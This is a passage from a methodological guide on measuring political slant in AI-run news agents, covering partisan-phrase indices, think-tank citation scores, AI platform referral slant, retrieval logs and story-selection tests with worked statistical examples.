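If everyday English favours the Democrats' terms, part of the conversational models' apparent tilt comes from the measure. A researcher can check for the same problem with a news agent by running two copies of it on one saved feed, one told to slant the news left and the other to slant it right. If the right-slanted copy scores about the same as the ordinary agent, the index can't be trusted to detect a slant to the right.

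For each model, Rozado collected 810 policy recommendations and 4,350 pieces of commentary on public figures, rather than news articles. One prompt, for example, requested ways to refine US policy on a given topic. The models wrote these texts without source documents, whereas a news agent works from such documents and takes some of its wording from them. The models, which include GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have also been superseded. The study is therefore better evidence about the method than about agents that publish today.

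### When the text contains few partisan phrases

The average newspaper in Gentzkow and Shapiro's sample used the listed phrases over 13,000 times in a year, and even the papers in the bottom quarter by circulation averaged over 4,000. An agent-run outlet may use them far fewer times, partly because it is small and partly because post-training may have taught its model to avoid loaded language.

This problem doesn't show up in the score, because the formula uses each phrase's share of the listed phrases and not how often listed phrases occur overall. If post-training removed nine tenths of the partisan phrases on both sides, the expected score would stay the same, but its standard error would roughly triple. Researchers should therefore publish the number of listed phrases per 1,000 words along with the score.

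Other versions of the index give a score of zero to text that contains no listed phrases, the same score as text that uses both sides' phrases equally. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) scored 6.9 million Reddit posts and comments from −1 to 1. It classed 59.4% of users as neutral, but those users had written only 17.9% of the comments. Comments averaged 34 words, so many of these users had probably not written enough to use a partisan phrase. The scores correlated positively but only modestly with those of seven machine-learning measures of political leaning.

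News articles are longer than Reddit comments, but they may still be too short for this method. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) trained a phrase model on congressional speeches from 2015 and 2016. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the ideology of legislators outside the training data, but at only 0.23 with human ratings of 250 television news segments of about 800 words each. The researchers chose segments from across the whole range of slant, which tends to raise correlations, so the model might do even worse on a typical week's news.

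Length can't be the whole explanation, though. Dutta and colleagues also tried a word-choice model that compared cable news segments with broadcast news and used no congressional speeches. Its correlation of 0.82 on the 224 cable segments in the same sample suggests that phrases learned from news work much better on news than phrases learned from speeches do. GPT-4o, rating the full set of segments directly, reached 0.92.

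When using a congressional phrase index, it makes more sense to pool an agent's articles over several months and calculate a single score than to score each article separately, which is otherwise the safest course.

### Differences that arise by chance

A researcher may also want to measure how distinctive an agent's language is, whichever way it leans. Small samples add noise to this measurement and also bias it, making any two writers look more different than they are.

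Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, examined this bias in congressional speech. They define partisanship by imagining an observer who starts out with no idea of a speaker's party and then hears one phrase. Partisanship is the probability that the observer can then be expected to assign to the speaker's true party:

partisanship = ½ × sum of *q*<sub>R</sub> × *ρ* + ½ × sum of *q*<sub>D</sub> × (1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* = *q*<sub>R</sub> / (*q*<sub>R</sub> + *q*<sub>D</sub>)

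For each phrase, *q*<sub>R</sub> and *q*<sub>D</sub> are the probabilities that a Republican and a Democrat will choose it, and *ρ* is the probability an observer assigns, after hearing it, to the speaker being a Republican. The result is 0.5 if the parties speak identically and 1 if they share no phrases.

The obvious estimate, which uses the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities, can overstate how much two agents' wording differs. Suppose two agents write in exactly the same way, and every phrase occurs twice in their combined output. By chance, about half the phrases will come from the same agent both times, and the calculation will count each of these as proof of who wrote it. The other phrases will be used once by each agent and give no information about the author. The estimate will be ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75, although the true value is 0.5.

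Gentzkow and colleagues demonstrated the bias by assigning speakers to parties at random. The estimate should then have been 0.5, but it was far higher, and the excess varied with the amount of speech in each Congress. A significant bias remained even after they discarded the rarest 99% of phrases. With uncorrected methods, speech appeared at least as partisan in the distant past as in recent decades.

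They offer two corrections. A leave-out estimate judges how partisan a phrase is from everyone's speeches except the speaker's own, so a speaker's chance habits can't count as evidence about that speaker. A penalised estimate fits a statistical model of speech that penalises differences between the parties, shrinking small ones to zero unless the data strongly support them. The model also adjusts for the speaker's state, gender and chamber, among other things. With the penalised estimate, an observer who heard a one-minute speech would have given the speaker's true party a probability of 54% in the 1870s, 57% around 1990 and 73% by 2008.

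To adapt the random-party test to a news agent, researchers can shuffle the labels "agent" and "human" within each pair of matched articles and recalculate the difference in wording. The result is the difference that chance produces. A leave-out estimate should omit a whole day's articles at a time, because articles from the same day repeat each other's phrases.

The bias matters less for the direction of slant. Small samples inflate the Jensen-Shannon divergence too, but they inflate a model's distance from both parties, so much of the excess cancels when Rozado subtracts one distance from the other. The original index is also less affected, because chi-squared ranking places rare phrases lower.

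### Phrases that follow the topic

An agent can easily write "estate tax" instead of "death tax", but it can hardly cover Harlow Creek's council vote without writing "minimum wage". Gentzkow and Shapiro list that phrase as Democratic. A story in which the diner owner blames the minimum wage for his closure would therefore move the agent's score towards the Democrats, regardless of the story's slant.

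The list contains many phrases like this, such as "Rosa Parks" and "credit card", which count as Democratic, and "natural gas" and "Grand Ole Opry", which count as Republican. Gentzkow and Shapiro had to drop one newspaper, the *Chicago Defender*, because it was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. A large share of its matches came from the phrase "African American", whose use in Congress strongly predicts liberal politics.

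Local outlets face a similar problem with place names, which can appear partisan because of which party represents the place. The most partisan phrases in Gentzkow and colleagues' analysis include "Calumet region" for the Democrats in 1947–48 and "Antelope Island" for the Republicans in 1967–68. Learning phrases from news instead of speeches doesn't remove the difficulty. *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?* (2020) tries to separate what a phrase refers to from its political connotation, using articles labelled by their publisher's politics. Phrases about foreign policy dominated the "right-center" group simply because the journal *Foreign Affairs* had that label.

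Gentzkow and colleagues sorted politicians' phrases into 22 topics and found that a speaker's choice of topic revealed much less about their party than their choice of words within a topic. This may not hold for news agents. If post-training removes "death tax" and "illegal aliens" but leaves "natural gas" and "minimum wage", most of the partisan phrases an agent still uses will reflect its choice of topic.

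Comparing human and agent articles about the same event largely removes the effect of topic, since both will need the same basic terms, such as "minimum wage". A researcher can also restrict the list of phrases to competing names for the same thing, such as "tax relief" and "tax breaks". This measures wording much more cleanly but leaves even fewer phrases to count.

### Phrases that change sides

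The party associated with a phrase can change over time. Gentzkow and colleagues estimate that in 1987–88 Republicans used "minimum wage" about 37 times per 100,000 phrases and Democrats 19 times. By 2005 the phrase was on the Democratic list, so the same article about Harlow Creek could score as Republican or Democratic depending on the year of the speeches it is compared with. "American people" shifted from Democratic in 2007–08 to Republican in 2015–16. Other phrases, such as "job creator", are partisan only while Congress is debating the relevant issue.

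Wang and colleagues updated the index with a new list from the 2021 Congressional Record, in which "American rescue plan" and "gun violence" are Democratic phrases and "gas prices" and "voter ID laws" are Republican ones. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) uses 98 "Gentzkow-Shapiro Partisan Phrases", but some of them, including "defund", "AOC" and "cancel culture", can't have come from the 2005 speeches. The list also contains single words that have nonpolitical meanings, so a simple count would treat "home equity" and "credit union" as signs of left-wing politics.

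The best list of partisan phrases for judging an agent's articles would come from speeches made in the same months, but with so little text, more phrases will look partisan by chance. Pooling many years of speeches, as Rozado did, may make a phrase that changed sides halfway through look neutral. A reasonable compromise is to use speeches from the current two-year Congress and check whether the agent's score changes much with speeches from the previous one.

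### Quotations

A reporter who quotes a senator saying "death tax" hasn't necessarily adopted the term. Gentzkow and Shapiro checked articles containing seven of their phrases and found that 10% of the matches were in quotations, compared with 36% of the matches for "death tax". About half the "death tax" matches were in definite or possible opinion pieces that their filters had missed.

Quotations could be far more common in agent-written news, especially in articles based on meeting transcripts, such as Daily News's. If the speakers at a council meeting keep saying "living wage", an accurate report will repeat it. The articles are therefore worth scoring both with and without their quotations. If the slant disappears without them, it comes from whom the agent quotes rather than how it writes.

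Even after quotations are removed, an article may contain phrases that the agent copied from a press release into its own sentences, where they look like the agent's choice. Researchers who have saved the pages that the agent read can count how often a partisan phrase in an article was already in the source. They can also look for substitutions, such as "death tax" where the source used "estate tax". These are probably the clearest evidence of slanted wording, because the agent changed a phrase it could have copied.

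### Countries with more than two parties

To score Redazione Zero or Moj Kraj, a researcher could group the country's parties into a left bloc and a right bloc and use experts' ratings of each party as the ideology scores. But a centrist or regional party may not belong in either bloc, and how the researcher classifies it will affect which phrases are on the list.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is easier to adapt, since a researcher can calculate an outlet's distance from each party separately. The result would show which party's wording was closest to Redazione Zero's and which was furthest from it, without placing the parties on one line. Small parties give fewer speeches, so chance would make their language look more distinctive than it is.

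In parliamentary systems, ministers defend budgets and announce programmes while the opposition attacks them, so a phrase list may separate government from opposition more than left from right. Gentzkow and colleagues adjusted for whether a speaker's party held the majority, and a study of Italy or Croatia would need a similar adjustment. Using speeches from before and after a change of government would help, since phrases characteristic of the left should remain so when it loses power.

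## Comparing the sources an agent cites

An agent can avoid every loaded phrase and still take most of its expert opinion from one side. *A Measure of Media Bias* (Groseclose and Milyo, 2005) introduced a score for this kind of slant in American news, which compares the organisations an outlet cites with those that politicians cite, much as the phrase index compares wording. Critics soon questioned whether reporters and politicians choose their sources for the same reasons. The score is harder to interpret for news agents, because what they cite also depends heavily on what their search tools find and which publishers give them access.

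### How the citation score works

Groseclose and Milyo started with a list of 200 prominent think tanks and policy groups, including the Brookings Institution and the National Rifle Association. They and their assistants searched the Congressional Record from 1993 to 2002 for members of Congress citing these groups. They measured each member's ideology using ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group that grades legislators on their votes. They used a version of the ratings that is comparable across years and between the two chambers, with higher scores being more liberal. The average Democrat scored 84.3 and the average Republican 16.1.

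They then counted how often 20 outlets cited the same groups in their news coverage, leaving out editorials, letters and book reviews. They wanted cases where a group was cited as a disinterested expert, so they also dropped citations that only criticised a group or that gave it a political label, such as "the conservative Heritage Foundation". When they put the labelled citations back, the *New York Times* moved 3.8 points to the right, because it labelled conservative groups more often than liberal ones. They consider this uneven labelling a bias in itself, and it would be easy to count in an agent's articles.

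To connect ideology to citations, they used a logit model, a standard way of describing choices among several options. The probability that a legislator with ideology *x* picks group *j* when citing a group is

P(*j*) = exp(*a*<sub>*j*</sub> + *b*<sub>*j*</sub> × *x*) / sum over all groups *k* of exp(*a*<sub>*k*</sub> + *b*<sub>*k*</sub> × *x*)

The term *a* covers whatever makes a group worth citing apart from politics, such as a reputation for careful research. The term *b* measures how the group's appeal changes as the legislator becomes more liberal. The formula for an outlet replaces *x* with an unknown score, *c*. A computer finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that make all the observed citations most probable.

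The model estimates a group's relative position from who cites it, so nobody has to decide whether the group is left-wing. Brookings has a *b* of 0.038 and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) has 0.026, so the odds of citing Brookings over AEI are slightly more than twice as high for the average Democrat as for the average Republican. This places Brookings to the left of AEI but doesn't show where either stands in absolute terms.

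A single dispute can distort a group's apparent position. Legislators who cited the American Civil Liberties Union had an average score of 49.8, almost exactly in the centre, because conservatives liked to mention its opposition to a campaign-finance bill. Mitch McConnell, a Republican senator, supplied more than an eighth of the citations, and without him the average rises to 55.9.

### A worked example

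Suppose there are only two groups, L and R. Legislators who score 80 cite L over R by 4 to 1, and legislators who score 20 cite them by 1 to 4. With two groups, the formula reduces to a straight line:

ln(citations of L / citations of R) = *a* + *b* × *x*

*a* and *b* are the differences between the two groups' coefficients. The left side is ln 4 = 1.386 when *x* is 80 and −1.386 when *x* is 20, so *b* is 2.772 / 60 = 0.0462 and the line crosses zero at 50. For an outlet that cites L twice as often as R, the left side is ln 2 = 0.693, so its score is 50 + 0.693 / 0.0462 = 65, and each additional 15 points doubles the ratio of L citations to R citations.

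A score based on few citations is imprecise. If the outlet cited L 20 times and R 10 times, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49 to 81, which includes the centre. With 200 and 100 citations, it narrows to between 60 and 70. Groseclose and Milyo chose a period for each outlet that they expected to yield at least 300 citations. A small agent-run outlet might need years to reach that number, particularly if it covers local news. If an outlet cited L 12 times and never cited R, the formula would give no finite score.

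### What the score showed

Groseclose and Milyo put the average American voter at 50.1, and 18 of the 20 outlets scored to the left of that.

| Outlet or politician | Score (higher is more liberal) |
|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal*, news pages | 85.1 |
| Average Democrat in Congress | 84.3 |
| Senator Joe Lieberman, a moderate Democrat | 74.2 |
| *New York Times* | 73.7 |
| *CBS Evening News* | 73.7 |
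| NPR's *Morning Edition* | 66.3 |
| *NewsHour with Jim Lehrer* | 55.8 |
| Average voter (estimate) | 50.1 |
| Fox News's *Special Report* | 39.7 |
| *Washington Times* | 35.4 |
| Average Republican in Congress | 16.1 |

All the outlets except the *Wall Street Journal* fell between the two parties' averages. The *Journal*'s score is surprising for a newspaper with conservative editorials, but it excludes those editorials and is based on only four months of coverage.

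### Do reporters and politicians cite for the same reasons?

The method assumes that the non-political appeal of each group, *a*, is the same for reporters as for legislators. *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?* (Nyhan 2012) gives several reasons to doubt this. Reporters often need someone who understands a technical subject, and they may call the liberal Center on Budget and Policy Priorities about a tax table without looking for a conservative to balance it. If liberal groups employ more such experts, reporters will cite those groups more often, whatever the reporters' politics. In the two-group example, a reporter in the exact centre who found L's experts twice as useful would score 65.

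Groups also market themselves to different audiences. The Heritage Foundation works hard to influence legislators, and if it succeeds, Congress will cite it more than the press does. The citation score would then count that success as slant in the press.

Groseclose and Milyo's counts suggest that legislators and news outlets cite groups for different purposes. Legislators cited the National Taxpayers Union 566 times, more than any other group, but the outlets cited it only 63 times. Legislators cited the Council on Foreign Relations 45 times, while the outlets cited it 403 times. Legislators often cite a group because it supports their bill, but that support is of little use to a reporter explaining a foreign crisis.

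They reply that such differences could bias the scores in either direction. For example, if reporters care more about quality but the better groups are conservative, the method will make the press look too conservative. They tested three rough indicators of scholarly quality: whether a group's website asked visitors to join, whether its staff had titles such as "fellow" or "economist", and whether its office was away from K Street, Washington's lobbying district. Controlling for these moved the average outlet's score by no more than three points. But, as Nyhan points out, the first two indicators put the Family Research Council in the same category as the RAND Corporation, so they may measure a group's self-presentation more than its expertise.

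In his book *Left Turn* (2011), Groseclose defends the scores by saying that they agree with Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrase index. Only six outlets appear in both studies, which is evidently too few to show whether the two measures agree. Nyhan found a correlation of 0.36 between them. It rises to 0.94 without the *Wall Street Journal*, which Groseclose thinks the phrase index may have scored wrongly. Removing only the *Washington Times* instead lowers it to −0.90.

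The scores also depend on when the articles were published. The *New York Times* data run from July 2001 to May 2002, when the September 11 attacks and the government's response dominated the news. Nyhan suggests that reporters may have balanced quotations from Bush administration officials with quotations from groups such as Amnesty International. The method counts Amnesty and ignores the officials, so a balanced article would look liberal. In *Shifting Ideologies?*, Gasper (2011) reanalysed the original data in four-year windows and found that all the outlets he analysed looked more moderate or more conservative in the later windows.

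Groseclose and Milyo say that none of the usual objections challenges their ranking of outlets. This is a fair reply to the objection about expertise, since a preference shared by all reporters would shift every outlet's score in the same direction. It does not answer the objection about timing, because they scored different outlets over different periods. Comparing articles about the same events would avoid that problem.

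### The average legislator as the zero point

Other critics objected to calling the result "bias". Gross, Shalizi and Gelman (2011), in *Remarks on Groseclose's Left Turn*, distinguish misrepresenting the world from failing to match the audience's opinions. They argue that the book's title and marketing suggest the first, but citation scores measure the second. They also object that only the media can be biased in Groseclose's model. It measures the media against legislators and advocacy groups, though both may be unrepresentative, for instance because candidates need large donations to run.

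Groseclose and Milyo had already answered part of this. They wrote that they were not measuring accuracy, and suggested "slant" for readers who dislike the word "bias". They also tried a more liberal centre of 54.0, based on Congress between 1975 and 1994, and 18 of the 20 outlets were still to its left. They also argued that a list with too many conservative groups wouldn't matter, because it would affect citations by Congress and the press alike. That argument addresses the list, but not the possibility that legislators are unrepresentative of the public.

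Their other defence of the zero point is that three of the four moderators in the 2004 presidential and vice-presidential debates came from the three programmes with the most central scores. They argue that if those programmes leaned to one side, the other side's campaign would not have accepted the moderators. This is weak evidence, since a campaign may accept a moderator for many reasons.

Gelman (2007), in *Measuring media bias*, was milder about the original paper. He was impressed by what it achieved on a hard problem, but agreed that "bias" was the wrong word because the paper doesn't measure an unbiased position. This criticism weakens the paper's claims about the centre more than its comparisons with named politicians. Someone who thinks Lieberman was right can still learn something from the finding that an agent's citations resemble his.

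### Scoring the people on screen

Television can give one side more exposure without citing any think tank. For *Measuring Dynamic Media Bias* (2022), Kim, Lelkes and McCrain scored CNN, Fox News and MSNBC by the political figures they showed. They looked for people who had appeared on the channels' news shows for at least ten hours in total between January 2010 and August 2020, according to Reissman's *Cable News Networks Have Grown More Polarized, Study Finds*. They based each person's ideology score on political donations, so someone who gave to Ted Cruz and Donald Trump counted as conservative. A channel's slant in any period was the average ideology score of the people it showed.

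For years Fox was to the right of the other two, but all three tended to shift left or right together. After the 2016 election they moved apart, mostly in their prime-time programmes. The scores also changed from week to week, so a single figure for each channel would have hidden much of the change. A news agent's slant could change just as quickly, which is a reason to report its source scores by week and by subject.

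The measure leaves out news anchors, and as The Hill noted, most anchors make no campaign contributions that researchers could use to score them. It also counts a guest's appearance the same way whether the host defers to the guest or attacks them. A version for text would have similar gaps, since it would cover the people an agent quotes but not what the agent writes in its own voice.

French researchers used speaking time instead. *Hosting Media Bias* covers 6.3 million radio and television shows from 2002 to 2020 and identifies the politics, if any, of 309,416 guests. It also counts politically engaged guests who are not politicians. According to the University of Mannheim's *After Takeover, French TV Channels Broadcast 50% More Far-Right Opinions*, the shift after the businessman Vincent Bolloré took over a group of channels looks larger when the count includes activists and commentators,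 whose speaking time the French regulator doesn't monitor. Similarly, an agent told to quote both parties equally could do so exactly and still fill the rest of each article with one side's activists.

Scoring individuals suits local news better than scoring think tanks. Members of Congress have probably never cited anyone in Harlow Creek, but some of the people quoted there will have made political donations. However, the diner owner is more likely to have donated than the dishwashers. If the measure drops everyone without a donation record, an article that quotes both may count as quoting only the owner.

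### Which sources AI platforms send people to

For an agent, the non-political appeal of a source includes things that hardly matter to a reporter, such as whether its website loads and how high it ranks in search results. Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, studied how AI platforms distribute attention among 8,082 news and media sites. They used monthly estimates of referral traffic, meaning visits from people who clicked through from another service, between January 2022 and December 2025. The organisation Media Bias/Fact Check had rated each site from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). A platform's slant index is

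slant index = sum over all sites of (site's share of the platform's referrals × site's rating)

Ordinary search scored −0.43 in 2025. Perplexity (−0.41) and Gemini (−0.42) scored almost the same, and Grok (−0.47) and ChatGPT (−0.48) were close. Claude was further left (−0.72), though its gap of 0.29 from ordinary search is small on a 20-point scale.

AI platforms and ordinary search referred readers to sites with similar average ratings, but the mix of sites differed. Sites rated centrist received between 53% and 66% of the AI platforms' referrals but only 31% of those from ordinary search, which sent more of its traffic to left-leaning and right-leaning sites that offset each other in the average. Researchers should therefore publish the distribution of an agent's sources as well as their average.

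AI referrals were also more concentrated than those from ordinary search. Zhou and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of the sites' traffic shares and multiplies the total by 10,000. Ordinary search scored 57, about what 175 equally popular sites would produce. Grok scored 166 and Perplexity 475, equivalent to about 60 and 21 equally popular sites. If a news agent's sources are as concentrated as Perplexity's, the slant of a few large publishers could largely determine its source score.

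### When publishers block crawlers

Publishers can use a file named robots.txt to tell an AI company's crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages, to stay away. By December 2025, 2,613 of the sites had at some point blocked the crawlers that fetch pages for ChatGPT's answers, 2,331 had blocked Perplexity's, 484 Claude's and 271 Grok's. Sites with centrist and centre-left ratings make up 52% of the sample but 75% to 92% of the sites that blocked each platform.

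To isolate the effect of blocking, Zhou and colleagues recalculated the slant index each month for the sites that remained open, weighting each by its search traffic in 2022. Changes in users' interests or in a platform's ranking could not affect this version of the index. For ChatGPT and Perplexity, the available sources shifted to the right, while Gemini's index stayed roughly flat. A news agent's citations could therefore move to the right even if its model, instructions and readers stayed the same.

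Access may also explain part of Claude's score, since its crawlers could still reach many centre-left sites that had blocked ChatGPT's. But access can't explain everything, because publishers blocked Grok even less often and Grok's index was close to that of ordinary search.

Blocking Perplexity cut a site's referrals from Perplexity by 46% to 48%. When the share of similar-sized sites blocking Perplexity (weighted by traffic) rose by 10 percentage points, a site's referrals rose by about 52%. The same increase among sites with a similar slant raised them by only about 4%. If a large centre-left newspaper blocks the crawler, the Perplexity referrals it loses will tend to go to other large sites, largely regardless of their politics.

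### Why referrals are not citations

A referral occurs only when an AI platform links to a site and a user clicks the link. Suppose a platform links to a left-leaning site and a right-leaning site 1,000 times each, and users click 6% of the links to the left-leaning site and 2% of the links to the other. The left-leaning site gets 60 visits and the right-leaning site gets 20, although the platform cited them equally. So Claude's index may partly reflect what its users ask and which links they prefer. A news agent picks its sources without any reader clicking on them, and it can also rewrite a page without linking to it, which creates no referral.

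Audits that count cited sources directly disagree about the direction of the tilt. Zhou and colleagues summarise two of them. In one, Aral and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews surfaced more right-leaning and centrist sources than ordinary search did. In the other, Yang found a tilt to the left. These results are too mixed to support a default assumption about a news agent's sources. All these measures also rate whole sites, so they miss differences between articles from the same site.

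### What a retrieval log adds

A newspaper's citations don't show which sources its reporters considered but didn't quote. For example, a reporter may have called the Heritage Foundation and got no answer. An agent's retrieval log can record its searches, the results in order, the pages that failed to load, the pages it opened and the pages it cited. A researcher can then compare the sources the agent cited with those it could have cited, rather than with those members of Congress cite.

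Suppose three agents each cover wage policy for a month, with groups L and R from the earlier example as their only sources.

| Agent | Pages retrieved (L / R) | Pages cited (L / R) | Citation score | Share of retrieved pages cited (L / R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 / 60 | 40 / 20 | 65 | 33% / 33% |
| B | 60 / 60 | 40 / 20 | 65 | 67% / 33% |
| C | 40 / 80 | 30 / 30 | 50 | 75% / 38% |

Agents A and B have the same citation score for different reasons. A cited the two groups at the same rate, and its tilt came from its search results. B had equal numbers of pages from each group to choose from and favoured L. Agent C looks perfectly balanced even though it cited L's pages at twice the rate of R's, because its search results leaned towards R. A reader with only the published articles could not tell A from B or see that C had a preference.

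The comparison is fairer if it also adjusts for other differences between pages. A researcher can reuse the logit formula but limit the sum to the pages that each search retrieved. The formula can then include each page's position in the results, date and relevance, as well as its source's politics. This partly answers Nyhan's objections. If an agent cites L only because L's pages rank higher, the coefficient for position should account for the difference.

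Researchers can also experiment by making an agent repeat a task with one detail changed, which they can't do with a human reporter. They can replay a saved search with the results in a different order, or swap the names of L and R on two statements and leave the text unchanged. If the agent then switches to the other statement, it is responding to the name.

A log can also miss some slant. The agent usually writes its own search terms, and "minimum wage job losses" will retrieve different pages from "minimum wage workers' income". Equal citation rates therefore don't rule out slant in agent A until someone has checked its queries. One way to check is to run a neutrally worded search on the same day and compare the results. A model can also name an organisation from its training data without retrieving anything.

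The log must include the pages the agent rejected as well as those it used. If an outlet saves only the pages the agent cited, a researcher can't calculate the last column of the table.

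## Measuring which stories an agent picks and leaves out

An agent that words its articles neutrally and cites both sides equally often can still slant the news through its choice of stories. *The Media Bias Detector* gives an example from a human newspaper. The *New York Times* ran ten front-page articles about Hillary Clinton's private email server in the eight days before the 2016 election. The server was a legitimate subject, and all ten articles could have been accurate and neutrally worded. A measure of wording or sources would not detect the decision to run so many.

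Readers have even less chance of noticing a story an outlet leaves out. Larcinese, Puglisi and Snyder (2010) point out in *Partisan Bias in Economic News* that someone who sees no news about a subject can't tell whether nothing happened or the newspaper ignored it. Researchers often can't tell either, because an archive doesn't list the stories editors turned down. Economists have got round this problem by studying subjects for which official records show how much there was to report.

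### Bad economic news under each party

A newspaper that favours Republicans has a reason to give high unemployment more coverage when the president is a Democrat. Larcinese and colleagues looked for this pattern in news about unemployment, inflation, the budget deficit and the trade deficit from 1996 to 2005, when first Bill Clinton and then George W. Bush was president.

They searched newspaper archives for keywords. For unemployment, they counted each paper's matching articles every month and divided by the number of articles containing the word "and", which stood in for the paper's total output. When they read 229 of the matches, 203 were relevant. They then fitted an equation for each newspaper:

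share = *a* + *b*<sub>1</sub> × *U* + *b*<sub>2</sub> × Δ*U* + *c* × *D* + *δ* × (*U* × *D*) + *e* × ln *s* + error

Here *U* is the unemployment rate, Δ*U* is its change since the previous month, and *s* is the paper's total number of articles. *D* is 1 under a Democratic president and 0 under a Republican. The coefficient *δ* measures how much more strongly coverage responds to unemployment under a Democrat, so a positive value suggests a pro-Republican choice of stories.

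At the *Fresno Bee*, *δ* was −0.87, meaning that for each extra percentage point of unemployment, the share of its articles about unemployment rose by 0.87 percentage points less under Clinton than under Bush. That is a big difference for a paper that gave unemployment only 1.35% of its articles on average. *δ* was much closer to zero at the *New York Times* (−0.075) and the *Detroit Free Press* (0.136).

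One newspaper's *δ* is weak evidence of slant because the period covers only two presidents. The September 11 attacks, for example, could have reduced economic coverage in every paper under Bush. Larcinese and colleagues therefore compared 101 newspapers by which party's candidates they tended to endorse. When unemployment was one percentage point above average, strongly Republican-endorsing papers ran about 10% fewer articles on it under Bush than under Clinton, while strongly Democratic-endorsing papers ran about 7% more.

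The pattern did not hold for every subject. Coverage of the budget deficit varied with the politics of a paper's readers rather than with the paper's endorsements, and coverage of inflation varied with neither. A result for the trade deficit disappeared when the researchers left out the *New York Times*. So a tilt on one subject is poor evidence of a tilt on others.

News agents don't endorse candidates, and RuntimeWire, founded in May 2026, has covered only one president. But a researcher who can rerun an agent doesn't have to wait for an election. The researcher can take a saved Harlow Creek feed and change only the mayor's party, Democratic or Republican, and whether local unemployment rose or fell. Suppose the agent is run 20 times on each version. Under a Democratic mayor, it publishes the story about rising unemployment 16 times and the story about falling unemployment 9 times. Under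 a Republican mayor, it publishes them 10 and 15 times. The equivalent of *δ* is then (16 − 9)/20 − (10 − 15)/20 = 0.60, a strong tilt against the Democrat.

### Scandals

Scandals offer a more direct test, since most embarrass only one party. Puglisi and Snyder (2010), in *Newspaper Coverage of Political Scandals*, studied how about 200 American newspapers covered 32 financial scandals between 1997 and 2007, 13 involving Democrats and 19 involving Republicans. They chose the scandals from official investigations by the FBI, the Justice Department and congressional ethics committees. A list based on press coverage would have omitted any scandal the press ignored.

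They counted articles that named the politician along with a word such as "indicted", "bribery" or "ethics". The count began the month before authorities announced the investigation and usually ended when the case did, or when the politician left office. Even so, only about 2.5 articles in 10,000 concerned an average scandal on the list. The main equation was

coverage = scandal effect + newspaper effect + *γ* × (*E* × *R*) + adjustments for local scandals + error

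*E* is higher for newspapers that tend to endorse Democrats, and *R* is 1 for a Republican scandal and −1 for a Democratic one. The scandal effect accounts for some scandals being bigger news than others, and the newspaper effect accounts for some papers covering all scandals more heavily. After these adjustments, *γ* measures whether papers give more space to scandals in the party they oppose.

Newspapers whose endorsements were more Democratic gave more coverage to Republican scandals relative to Democratic ones. A difference of one standard deviation in endorsements, roughly the gap between the *Chicago Tribune* and the *Denver Post*, went with a difference in relative coverage equal to 26% of the average coverage of a scandal. The effect was just as large when opinion pieces were excluded, and dropping any single scandal barely changed it.

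These results compare newspapers with each other. They can't show whether the press as a whole favours one party, because the 13 Democratic scandals may have been more or less serious than the 19 Republican ones. To score an agent-run outlet, a researcher would likewise compare its coverage of each scandal with human outlets' coverage.

A small outlet will rarely cover a senator's indictment, so the list of scandals should come from the area it covers. For a town, the list could consist of ethics complaints against councillors and critical findings by auditors. Puglisi and Snyder suspect that slant may be greater for minor officials, because editors can more easily choose which of those officials' scandals to cover. Redazione Zero is difficult to measure this way, because its ban on crime and court reporting could exclude most scandals that reach an official investigation.

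### Tracking topics and events

Keyword searches work for a few subjects the researcher has picked in advance. The Media Bias Detector instead tracks, in near real time, whatever large outlets put at the top of their homepages. It began in January 2024 with ten publishers, including the *Guardian* and Breitbart, and now covers 21.

Five times a day, the system saves each homepage and ranks the articles by their distance from the top, the size of their headlines and their pictures. It downloads the top 30 and labels the top 20. Language models assign each article to one of 36 topics and score its tone and political lean from −5 to +5, writing an explanation before each score. They score the headline separately.

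The system finds articles about the same event by converting each article into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and linking pairs whose similarity is above 0.8. A language model then names each group, adds articles the threshold missed and removes any that don't belong. The system also groups similar factual sentences within an event, so a researcher can see which facts each outlet printed as well as which events it covered.

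In 2024 the ten original publishers ran over 8,000 articles about who was winning the presidential race and about 3,000 on all policy topics combined. Breitbart, and to a lesser extent Fox News, gave immigration policy much more attention than CNN or the *Guardian* did. Outlets tended to write more about the party they opposed. So running many stories about a party doesn't mean an agent favours that party, and researchers should count favourable and unfavourable stories separately.

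The project's topic and event labels are a reasonable basis for measuring story selection, but its political lean scores need more caution. In human checks, annotators accepted the topic label for 86.5% of more than 2,500 articles, and most of the rejected labels were for articles that could reasonably have had two topics. The event groups scored 0.97 on F1, which accounts for both missed and wrongly included articles, but that test covered only one day's news. For political lean, three doctoral students read 50 articles and clearly agreed with GPT-4o's analysis 73% of the time. In all these checks, the annotators saw the model's answer before giving their own, which probably raised agreement.

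Adding an agent-run outlet to such a system would reveal prominent events that the agent ignored. But the system would still miss any event that every outlet ignored. It would also miss most of a local agent's choices, because national outlets don't cover Harlow Creek's council.

### Logging the candidates

A log can show which stories and sources an agent passed over. It should contain the whole feed, the score the agent gave each item, the shortlist, all the drafts and the reason for each rejection. Redazione Zero's daily editorial can't replace such a log, because a separate AI editor writes it after the selection, and the reasons in the editorial may not be the ones that determined the choice.

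Suppose one day's log contains 100 stories favourable to the government and 100 unfavourable ones. The researcher has classified them from the original items, without knowing which ones the agent ran.

| | Run | Not run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Unfavourable | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of running each kind of story:

odds ratio = (12 / 88) / (18 / 82) ≈ 0.62

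An agent with no preference would have an odds ratio of 1, and a value below 1 means that favourable stories had worse odds. The 95% confidence interval is

exp[ln 0.62 ± 1.96 × √(1/12 + 1/88 + 1/18 + 1/82)] ≈ 0.28 to 1.37

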